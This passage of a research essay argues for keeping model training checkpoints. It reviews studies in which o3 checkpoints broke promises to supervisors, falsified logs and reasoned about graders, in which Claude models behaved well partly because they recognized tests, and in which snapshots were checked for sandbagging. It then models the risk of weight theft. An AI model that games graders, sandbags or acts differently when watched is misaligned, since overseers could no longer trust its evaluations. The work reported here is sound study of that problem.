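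A second experiment tested a more serious choice on only the earliest and latest checkpoints. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if they had said that it rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. In a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

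The comparison between checkpoints is more trustworthy than any single gap. For instance, the invented documents may describe the grader more convincingly than they describe users, but every checkpoint was given the same documents, so this alone cannot explain a rise in the gap. A later checkpoint might still absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because it reasons for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that they did not account for the results. The pairs without the grader are weaker evidence against these explanations than they appear, because a model with almost no preference between users and leadership will show almost no gap however well it recalls the documents.

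Two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests also provided a check on the method. On one style feature, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more strongly.

With the late checkpoint alone, the team could have shown that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, but not that RL had strengthened this dependence. The released o3 would have been even less useful, since it had also gone through safety training. Two checkpoints were enough for the honesty result, and the other two mainly helped show that the change in coding style was a trend. The biggest weakness is that all four come from a single run, which more checkpoints from that run would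 not fix. An early and a late checkpoint from each of several runs would be more informative.

The study also shows how experiments can multiply a small archive of checkpoints. For o3, the team adjusted all the weights in each fine-tuning run, so the style experiment alone produced 144 additional complete, runnable models from four checkpoints. A limit on stored checkpoints will therefore achieve little unless it also covers the copies that experiments create.

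### Reasoning that appeared during training and was gone at release

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) had already studied the same stretch of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They examined the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut is metagaming, even if it hasn't concluded whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

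Evaluation awareness is a narrower form of metagaming in which the model recognizes that it is being tested. Over the run, the share of alignment tests in which o3 stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the rise does not fit the explanation that longer reasoning creates more opportunities to mention a grader. According to OpenAI, the model also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards. This suggests that it had become more inclined to raise the subject rather than more able to recognize a test.

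Incentives also affected evaluation awareness. In one question-and-answer test, it rose over training when the prompt told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when the prompt said that scoring below the threshold would block it.

The checkpoints also showed a change in o3's vocabulary during training. Early in the run, it rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean some outside system of oversight or scoring. Finding these words took extensive manual reading. Researchers with only a late checkpoint might have dismissed them as noise, but comparing it with earlier checkpoints showed the words taking on their new meaning.

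Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where high scores block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

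The log test is the best example in this literature of behavior that researchers would have missed by studying only the final model. The released o3 almost never falsified logs or mentioned oversight, so someone with only that model would have had little reason to investigate further. The late checkpoint did both in more than half of its samples. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether later training had taught the model to be honest for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

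Two checkpoints were enough to discover the fall, but anything that changed between them could have caused it. A checkpoint from the end of each later stage would have narrowed down the cause. Even a complete set would not show whether the model had stopped having such thoughts or only stopped writing them, because that requires a method that reads the model's internals. The late checkpoint is also useful for testing such a method, because its written reasoning is still open and researchers can compare an internal detector's output with the text. OpenAI is using current models in this way while their reasoning is still readable.

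### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic directly compared the internals of an early post-training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those of the finished model, a method called model diffing. It reported the work in the model's *System Card* (2025), the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, checked that it still reconstructed activations well at other snapshots, and looked for the features that had strengthened most.

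On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the ten features that strengthened most related to fake or invented material. Anthropic labelled the four that stood out "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content", "machine-generated text", and "rationalism and AI safety". For one set of invented scenarios, called honeypots, Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone, so the results could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. The features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

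Anthropic then tested whether these features affected behaviour. During each run, it pushed the model's activations away from a chosen direction at every token, which suppresses whatever that direction represents. Of the 14 directions it tried, four were the features from the comparison, six were other features, and four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "fictional scenario" versus "real scenario".

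| Test | Stated evaluation awareness before suppression | Harmful actions before suppression | Highest rate of harmful actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing ten random features caused no harmful actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. Most of the chosen directions had a smaller effect than the maximum in the table, and some had none. Even the maximum was below the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was roughly 11% with nothing suppressed. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests, and that the model had also improved in ways that did not depend on recognizing them.

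Repeating the experiment on an earlier snapshot provided evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Suppression nearly always removed the snapshot's stated evaluation awareness completely. It also caused more harmful actions than in the final model, in some cases more than Sonnet 4 had committed. So something apart from test recognition seems to have improved between that snapshot and the final model. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic chose the strength of the suppression by trial and error, and the earlier snapshot may have been easier to disrupt.

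Anthropic also needed the earlier snapshot to test whether the features predicted good and bad behaviour without any suppression. The final model so often stated that it was being tested that too few other responses remained for reliable statistics, and it took no harmful actions on the honeypots anyway. Anthropic therefore took 1,000 samples from the earlier snapshot. Among the samples in which the model did not state that it was being tested, the features predicted which responses would be harmful only slightly better than chance. This gives developers a reason to keep a checkpoint from early post-training, since it may still show behaviour that later training made too rare to study.

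Anthropic could have done much of the suppression work with the final model alone, because ten of the 14 directions did not come from the comparison. But it needed two snapshots to find that the four features had grown and to compare the final model's sensitivity to suppression with the earlier version's. It also needed the snapshot used to train the autoencoder, if that was a different one.

Another method in the same system card needs no access to internals beyond the score, or logit, that a model gives each possible next token:

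$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

At *α* = 0 this is the new model, and at *α* = −1 it is the old one. At *α* = 1 it exaggerates the differences between the new model and the old, which can make rare behaviour appear. On the honeypots, the exaggerated model more often, and often sooner, produced text stating that it was in a test. Anthropic tried both an earlier snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model. An already released model can therefore sometimes replace an intermediate checkpoint, though the difference then includes everything that changed between two separate models.

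The suppression method gave mixed results when OpenAI tried similar directions on the late o3 checkpoint and the released o3. On some tests, pushing the model either towards or away from "evaluation" removed misaligned actions, so the directions probably did not capture the right concept in o3.

### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one set of weights, contains the closest recent equivalent. Anthropic measured how often the model internally represented that something would grade its work, mainly using a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions in ordinary words. Anthropic applied the autoencoder to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, and a second model judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader. The second model also distinguished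 between noting that a grader exists and planning how to exploit it.

Both forms became more common over successive snapshots, mainly in training tasks that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. Merely noting the grader increased more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer transcripts, and nearly all the awareness that the autoencoder found was unstated. The autoencoder's descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic checked them against simpler probes, which broadly agreed.

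When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness, the model was less likely to describe small decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or say it was following instructions. The effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

Researchers could have measured how common grader awareness was at the end of training from the final model alone, but they needed earlier checkpoints to see that it had grown. Anthropic ran this study on another version of the model, which differed from the final Mythos 5 in important ways, and was not confident that the released model had developed in the same way. If a team keeps checkpoints only from an experimental run, its findings may not apply to the model it releases.

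For most of Mythos 5's post-training, Anthropic also ran probes on every transcript from RL. This produces a far more continuous record than a few saved snapshots, and someone who stole the record could not run it as a model. But a probe detects only what its makers thought to look for beforehand. Anthropic tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, so if it had kept only their features and deleted the weights, it could not have tried again with a better tool.

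Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's results showing the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly older than Mythos 5. Snapshots from early in Opus 4.8's training produced text speculating about what a grader would check, and an activation monitor found signs of unstated grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes.

### Testing snapshots for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test snapshots because the final model does not always score highest on dangerous tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards or harmlessness training, and the release candidate. Some did better on biological and chemical weapons questions, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic took the best score from any snapshot in each area.

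Helpful-only snapshots matter because a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure scores the same as one that doesn't know it. Testing only the final model would therefore have risked underestimating what someone else could do with its weights. Taking the highest score across several snapshots will sometimes select a lucky one, but for a safety limit, overestimating a capability is better than underestimating it. Losing a helpful-only snapshot would be especially bad because a thief would not have to train it to stop refusing.

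Test scores remain available after the weights are deleted, so this use justifies keeping snapshots until testing ends, but not necessarily for years. The exception is when a test later turns out to have been flawed or too easy.

Anthropic used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from a pool that included two partially trained snapshots and the final one, and had a model search them for sandbagging or refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a critical review by thezvi, quotes the system card on this check. The check depends on a sandbagging model sometimes saying so in its visible reasoning, and the reviewer doubts that developers can count on this for long. Metagaming nearly disappeared from o3's log test, which makes that doubt more serious. More snapshots would not help if all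 of them had learned not to mention sandbagging in their reasoning.

### What outsiders can compare

People outside the companies can compare finished models. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared it with the previous version, Fable 5.1, on a coding test that invites cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This is a quick and tentative result from one environment, but it suggests that something changed between the two releases. Outsiders cannot find out which stage of training caused the change without intermediate checkpoints.

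Outsiders depend on what the developer publishes about a model's internals. Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped its behaviour. The figures for three earlier releases were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the system card, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring the effect would take something like the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5, which require control over a model's activations.

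Nobody can repeat any of the checkpoint studies without the developer's cooperation. Apollo Research helped to design and run the o3 experiments, but an OpenAI employee carried out most of the training. Anyone can use Olmo 3's public checkpoints to look for evaluation awareness in a less capable model, and outside evaluators sometimes get access to a frontier model before release. Neither kind of access lets an independent team choose other checkpoints from the same o3 or Claude run. That choice can greatly affect the result, as it did in the OLMo 2 experiment with random rewards, where the outcome depended heavily on which mid-training checkpoint the runs started from.

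## Estimating what each stored checkpoint adds to the risk of theft

The coding-style experiment on o3 turned four checkpoints into 148 runnable models, including the originals. That count alone is a poor measure of the risk of theft, which also depends on where the models were stored and who could access them.

### Checkpoints, copies and places

Broadly, the likelihood of theft depends on how many places store the weights and how many people have access to them, while the amount a thief gets depends on which checkpoints are stored. A place is a system with its own access controls, such as a storage cluster, a research server or a backup service. Each person with access adds another way in, much as each place does. Different checkpoints contain weights from different points in training, whereas copies of one checkpoint contain the same weights, so a thief who has one copy gains nothing from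 a second. Either kind of collection may be kept in one place or spread across many.

The finished model is usually copied to more places than any intermediate checkpoint. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, contrasts models in public use, which run on rented hardware in shared, widely scattered data centres, with training, which tends to run on uniform, more tightly controlled clusters. An intermediate checkpoint that never leaves the training cluster may therefore be less exposed than the released model, but it loses that advantage once someone moves it to a research server.

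*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests limiting the number of locations that hold a model's weights, keeping them in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. Inspectors could then watch every use of the model, which they could not do if a copy were running somewhere they did not know about.

### RAND's rules on copies

At SL2, the level meant to stop professional hackers making moderate efforts, RAND accepts that researchers will copy weights to other servers to work on them. Every copy must meet the same requirements as the original, including strong encryption, with the keys in a dedicated management system, and an uneditable log of every access. The developer must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

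At SL3, which should also stop criminal syndicates and insiders, researchers can no longer make their own copies. The weights are stored in a small number of centrally managed locations. One of these can be a research environment, so SL3 does not rule out a research archive. Each further full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the developer fixes the number of copies in advance. The machines that hold the weights must not also run less secure applications.

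At both levels, the rules limit storage locations, copying and the people with access, but not how many different checkpoints a location may hold. An archive of twenty checkpoints can therefore comply if it is kept in an approved location, whereas even one checkpoint on a forgotten server violates the rules. The rules do not specify how to treat models that researchers fine-tune from a checkpoint. Because these models can be run as readily as the original, it is safest to assume they need the same protection.

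RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies", such as checkpoints left over from training or a researcher's copy that was meant to be temporary. These files are a concern because people may forget they exist. Extra copies have exposed data in other industries. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a thief took a laptop on which a US government employee had kept records on 17.5 million veterans and service members. Companies have also thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them, so deleting a checkpoint reduces the risk only if the file is also gone from backups and discarded disks.

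RAND treats different kinds of attack as independent paths to the weights. Money spent on closing one path does not make up for leaving another open, and a thief who finds a poorly guarded copy can ignore the defences around the main one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo repeats the warning about extra copies and wants developers to harden every interface to the weights, including those their own staff use.

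### A simple model of the risk

A little arithmetic makes these points clearer, but its probabilities are invented because nobody has good data for real ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and the leaks RAND counts, such as that of Meta's LLaMA, are too few to estimate a rate from. The lack of public cases is not very reassuring, because many of the security experts RAND consulted said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

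Suppose that store *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of losing its weights to a thief within a year, and that thefts from different stores are independent. The probability of at least one theft is then

$$P=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If twenty stores each have an independent 1% chance of being stolen from, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Keeping all the files in one such store reduces the chance to 1%.

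| Arrangement | Chance of a theft within a year | What one break-in yields |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint in one store | 1% | That checkpoint |
| Twenty copies of one checkpoint in twenty stores | 18% | That checkpoint |
| Twenty different checkpoints in twenty stores | 18% | One of the twenty |
| Twenty different checkpoints in one store | About 1% | Up to all twenty |

The last figure is approximate because a bigger archive may attract more theft attempts, and because more checkpoints usually mean more projects and more people with access. That indirect effect is probably the main way extra checkpoints in a single store make theft more likely.

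The thief may also be unable to take everything. The working weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would keep only 4 bits per weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. Each checkpoint would then take up half a terabyte, and twenty would take up 10 terabytes. Moving that much data takes longer than moving one checkpoint and is easier to notice, so a thief in a hurry would take only the most useful one. The twentieth stored checkpoint therefore adds much less to the expected loss than the first, unless it is more useful than the others.

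The formula also shows that one poorly secured copy can account for most of the risk. Suppose the main store has a 0.1% chance of theft and a forgotten research server with the same weights has a 5% chance. The chance that the weights are stolen from at least one of them is about 5.1%. Halving the risk at the main store, at great expense, would lower that total by only about 0.05 percentage points, while deleting the forgotten copy would lower it to 0.1%.

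### Where independence fails

Real stores are not independent. If all twenty run the same software, one flaw may give an attacker access to all of them. RAND notes that well-resourced attackers look for flaws in widely used software because they can use each flaw against many targets. Stores can also share staff. Some staff hold emergency "break glass" access that may include every relevant encryption key, so taking over one such account could give an attacker access to every store. An intruder in one store may also find passwords there for others.

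If each of twenty stores has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is between 1% and 20%, depending on how the thefts are linked. It is 1% if a theft from one store always comes with thefts from all the others, but then everything is stolen. It is 20% if no two stores ever have thefts in the same year. Splitting an archive across twenty servers with the same software and administrators can therefore add some of the risk of having many stores without reliably limiting how much is stolen.

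Attackers also choose their targets and make repeated attempts. RAND scores each attack's feasibility for a single operation, and warns that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If an attacker probes every store and then concentrates on the weakest, the risk of theft depends almost entirely on that store's security rather than on the average.

When the released model is already in many places, one more research store adds little risk if it is as well guarded as the others and holds nothing more dangerous. For example, if the model is in thirty stores, each with a 1% chance of theft, the formula gives a total risk of 26%, and another such store adds only 0.74 percentage points. But a research archive can be less well guarded than the other stores and can hold more dangerous models. Its weaknesses also matter more as the rest of the company's security improves, because each remaining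 gap then makes up a larger share of the total risk.

### What a thief would gain from checkpoints of different stages

RAND does not rank checkpoints by training stage. The ranking below is an inference from what is known about how models develop.

| Checkpoint | Likely worth to a thief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First few percent of pretraining | Very low | Finishing the training would cost almost as much as starting again |
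| Middle of pretraining | Low to moderate | The thief still needs a great deal of data and computing power |
| End of pretraining or mid-training | High | Fairly cheap further training can make it useful |
| Late post-training | Close to that of the released model | It can do nearly everything the released model can |
| Late "helpful-only" version | At least that of the released model | It has no safeguards to remove |

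OLMo 2 7B's scores on the how-to benchmark fit this ranking. They were close to zero early in pretraining and more than doubled between the end of pretraining and the finished model. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining is probably closer in value to the finished model than these scores alone suggest. In the reinforcement-learning experiments on the same model, a short period of training made that checkpoint far better at word problems but did not help one from early in pretraining.

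Those experiments also showed that two checkpoints with the same score can differ greatly in how much they gain from such training. A developer estimating what a stolen checkpoint would be worth should therefore test it both before and after some further training.

Such training need not be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe post-training techniques as typically cheap relative to the gains they bring, and warn that small teams could use them to make public base models more capable. A thief could do the same with a stolen base model. If the model was trained like Olmo 3 Think 32B, stealing the base model would save the thief more than four-fifths of the training time. The share is smaller for models with longer post-training, so their base models are less valuable to steal.

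However, a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through a very large run may be more capable than a finished small model. Comparing a checkpoint with the best open-weight model available at the time is therefore a better way to judge its risk than looking at how early it was saved. If the checkpoint would be no more capable than the open model even after cheap further training, a thief would gain little by stealing it instead of downloading the open one. An old checkpoint therefore becomes less dangerous as open models catch up, and a developer can reassess its risk after a year or two.

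RAND allows protection to depend on a model's assessed risk, and suggests that developers could apply strict measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. By that logic, a low step number isn't enough to justify moving an early checkpoint to a less restricted store, and someone has to test it first.

Helpful-only checkpoints, which Anthropic uses to test for dangerous capabilities, need separate treatment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtained a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and distribute the result at scale. If so, a helpful-only checkpoint mainly saves the thief some work. That would matter little to a state agency with its own machine-learning team, but it could matter much more to a criminal group without that expertise, or if the files leak to the public and people can misuse them at once. Since ordinary users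 never need this version, the developer has no reason to keep it in as many places as the released model.

Nevo argues that AI companies suffer only a fraction of the potential damage when someone compromises their systems. A company that weighs a checkpoint's research value only against its own likely losses from theft will therefore keep too many checkpoints.

### Whether a series of checkpoints gives away the method

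A thief might also want to learn how the developer trained the model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone with stolen weights can run and adapt the model immediately without doing any research, while someone with a stolen training method can use it for several generations of models, but only with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. Such knowledge can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

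Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. They also list training checkpoints, experimental branches and abandoned code as leftover material that might contain sensitive implementations. These remarks are brief and do not show how much a series of checkpoints would reveal beyond what the last one reveals.

A thief could work out some of how a model was built and trained from its stored checkpoints. The final weights alone may be enough to infer the architecture. With a series of checkpoints, the thief could also measure how far the weights moved between saves, which gives clues to the learning rate and to where one training stage ended and the next began. The thief could also test each checkpoint to find out which stages improved which abilities. The weights would not directly provide the training data, the rules for filtering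 it or the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and these may well be the hardest parts to reproduce.

A full recovery checkpoint reveals more about the training method than the weights alone, because it also contains optimizer state and bookkeeping data. Removing these hides part of the method, but a thief could still run the model. Researchers' notes on which stage and data produced each checkpoint may reveal more than any of the weights, and a developer can easily store them separately.

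Suppose an archive keeps its late checkpoints in one store and its early ones in another, and each store has an independent 1% chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets the complete series is 0.01%, and the early checkpoints are worth little by themselves. Splitting the late checkpoints between the two stores would be a mistake, because a theft from either store would then give the thief a highly capable model.

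### How many people may have access

RAND's benchmark for SL3 caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data can leave. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND gives their reasons only briefly, but other parts of its report help explain both positions.

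The reason to authorize only a small number of people is largely the risk from insiders, which the experts generally agreed was significant. Each authorized person also has accounts and devices that an outsider might take over. Recruiting an employee is easier than many people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who they are. For instance, a spy can pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company should be more open. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance per year of becoming the source of a theft (another invented figure), the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 2% for 20 people and 9.5% for 100.

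Those who oppose drastic cuts can point out that safer software and better monitoring could lower the chance per person. If these reduced it to 0.01%, the total for 100 people would be 1%, lower than for 20 people without those protections. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Drastic cuts would also slow research, and RAND says that more restrictive interfaces to the weights can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity.

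Part of the dispute may be about what counts as access. RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights is already in the low tens, but its limit for restricted use is 100. The two sides could agree on both limits if they trusted the restrictions. But a single flaw in the interface could let any of the 100 take the weights, which would raise the chance of theft for all of them at once. The stronger the attacker a developer plans for, the stronger the case for the smaller limit.

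Better evidence about attackers might not end the argument. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting training methods, neither those who called for strong security nor those who stressed its drawbacks generally disputed the other side's concern. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the drawbacks in a particular organization. For checkpoint research, the answer depends partly on how many projects run at once. In the o3 study of beliefs about the grader, an OpenAI employee did most of the training, so a single project may need only a few people with broad access to the weights. A department with a dozen such projects could easily need more than twenty.

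## What the open checkpoint suites contain

Researchers can use public checkpoints without adding to the risk of theft, and several organisations publish them, mostly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The main suites are EleutherAI's Pythia; Ai2's OLMo; Amber and Crystal from LLM360, a group that publishes fully open models; Hugging Face's own SmolLM3; and BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration. PolyPythias repeats the training of the smaller Pythia models with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run.

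| Suite | Model sizes (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Stages | Runs per size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B, in two versions | 300 billion | 154 per model | Pretraining | 1 per version | Public, in exact order |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14M to 410M | 300 billion | 154 per run | Pretraining | 10 | Public, in exact order for each run |
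| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Up to 6 trillion | Step labels mostly in thousands | Pretraining to RL | 1 | Public, with code and logs |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | Step labels mostly in thousands | Pretraining to RL | 1 | Public, with code and logs |
| Amber and Crystal | 7B each | More than 1 trillion | At least 20 each | Pretraining | 1 | Amber mostly ordinary text, Crystal more code |
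| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2 trillion | At least 29 | Three stages of base training | 1 | Main sources and stage boundaries documented |
| BLOOM | 5 sizes, 560M to 7.1B, and 176B | 350 billion | At least 8 per model | Pretraining | 1 | Share of each language documented |

The standard downloads for Pythia and the OLMo models contain ready-to-run weights but no optimizer state. EleutherAI also hosts some Pythia checkpoints in the format of its training software. Old links can fail, so anyone who plans to resume a run should first open the files and confirm that the optimizer state is there. In 2025, the user rahuln posted a question titled *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)* after failing to find the optimizer files for the first OLMo 7B at the addresses in an older guide.

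### Choosing a suite for the question

Pythia is the best choice for comparing model sizes. Every model saw the same text in the same order, with the same number of tokens per step, so by step 20,000 the smallest and largest models had trained on the same data. Biderman and colleagues kept the design consistent across sizes even where they expected this to make some models worse. They also provide a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text used at each step.

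Pythia is also the best of these suites for studying the very beginning of training. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia, the preference began to develop before 100 million tokens, or about step 48, and the suite has six checkpoints between the start and that point. Olmo 3 has no published checkpoints near that point, so the team could not tell whether the preference began as early in Olmo 3.

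EleutherAI trained a second version of each Pythia model on the same collection of text, the Pile, after removing near-duplicate documents. This left only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through the data about one and a half times. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that this reintroduces the repetition that the cleaning removed. Comparing the two versions is therefore not a clean test of what duplicate text does to a model. Researchers can instead use the cleaned version to study the effect of a second pass, by comparing checkpoints from before and after it begins at around step 98,700.

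Olmo 3 is the strongest choice for studying post-training. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from within the post-training stages as well as at the end of each, while the OLMo 2 releases that most studies use have one model per stage. Researchers can also download the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs and the RL tasks. For the branch that goes straight from the base model to RL, Ai2 checked the tasks for overlap with the earlier training data. This matters because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, a model that saw the test questions in mid-training can appear to learn as much from meaningless rewards as from correct ones.

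The public data and code also let outsiders recreate some missing checkpoints. For a study of evaluation awareness, a group called cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning for Olmo 3 Think 32B, using Ai2's data in its original order. The group published checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 as *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. This was practical because the missing stretch was short, whereas recreating a checkpoint from late pretraining would take far more compute.

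For the 32B Olmo 3 model, Ai2 ran two mid-training runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens, then merged the resulting weights. The mid-training checkpoints therefore do not form a single continuous series. A sudden change at the merge could come from the merging itself, so researchers should examine each run separately before comparing them with the merged model.

Researchers with questions about languages can choose among SmolLM3, the Swiss Apertus models, and BLOOM, which covers 46 natural languages. BLOOM has few checkpoints, and SmolLM3's start late. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured how far models use shared internal representations for different languages. One measure was already high at SmolLM3's earliest checkpoint, so the suite can't be used to find when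 it first rose. That checkpoint is from step 40,000, by which point the model had trained on roughly 95 billion tokens if tokens per step stayed constant.

Comparing Amber and Crystal can help researchers test whether a result depends on the training data. They are about the same size and come from the same developer, but Amber was trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Each was trained only once, so a difference between them could also be due to chance or to another design choice.

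*Apertus 1.5* (2026), published in October, describes models with major intermediate checkpoints and a separate download for each post-training stage. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the final models or the post-training checkpoints. In July, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promised intermediate checkpoints for a model called Soofi S.

The word "open" alone is a poor guide to what a release contains. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a survey of 41 model releases, counts 14 as open-source or reproducible. All 14 provided access to their training code and enough information to reproduce the data, while none of the 27 open-weight releases provided either.

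### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so researchers with only one run cannot tell which of the model's features would appear again in another run.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine further runs for each of five small Pythia sizes. With the original runs, this gives 50 runs and more than 7,000 checkpoints. Accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. The two exceptions were both 410M models, and these were also the only two runs whose loss suddenly spiked during training.

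Runs with similar accuracy did not always give the same answers. The team measured agreement on individual multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. A single run is therefore better evidence of a model's average accuracy than of which questions it gets right.

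In PolyPythias, each new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so researchers cannot tell from these runs alone which one caused a difference. For the 160-million-parameter model, EleutherAI has published extra runs in which only the starting weights differ from the original. Researchers can also train their own small models on Pythia's ordered data, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does with 31-million-parameter models.

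The largest model in PolyPythias has 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues also describe an earlier set of ten 7B models trained with different seeds, each with 21 intermediate checkpoints, but its makers had not released them. At the model sizes where post-training is most interesting, researchers will usually have only one public run to work with.

### Duplicate, missing and mislabelled checkpoints

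Users have found serious errors in several suites. Holmström and colleagues examined 40 BLOOM checkpoints, eight from each of the five smaller sizes, and found that ten were byte-identical copies of one another, in five pairs:

| BLOOM model | Step labels with identical files |
|---|---|
| 560M | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| 1.7B | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 1.7B | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| 3B | 200,000 and 250,000 |
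| 7.1B | 100,000 and 200,000 |

They dropped both checkpoints in each pair because they could not tell which label was correct. This left the 1.7B model with only four checkpoints, all from the middle of its run. The 560M pair could be the most misleading, since a researcher who compared its two files would conclude that the model had learned nothing in 490,000 steps.

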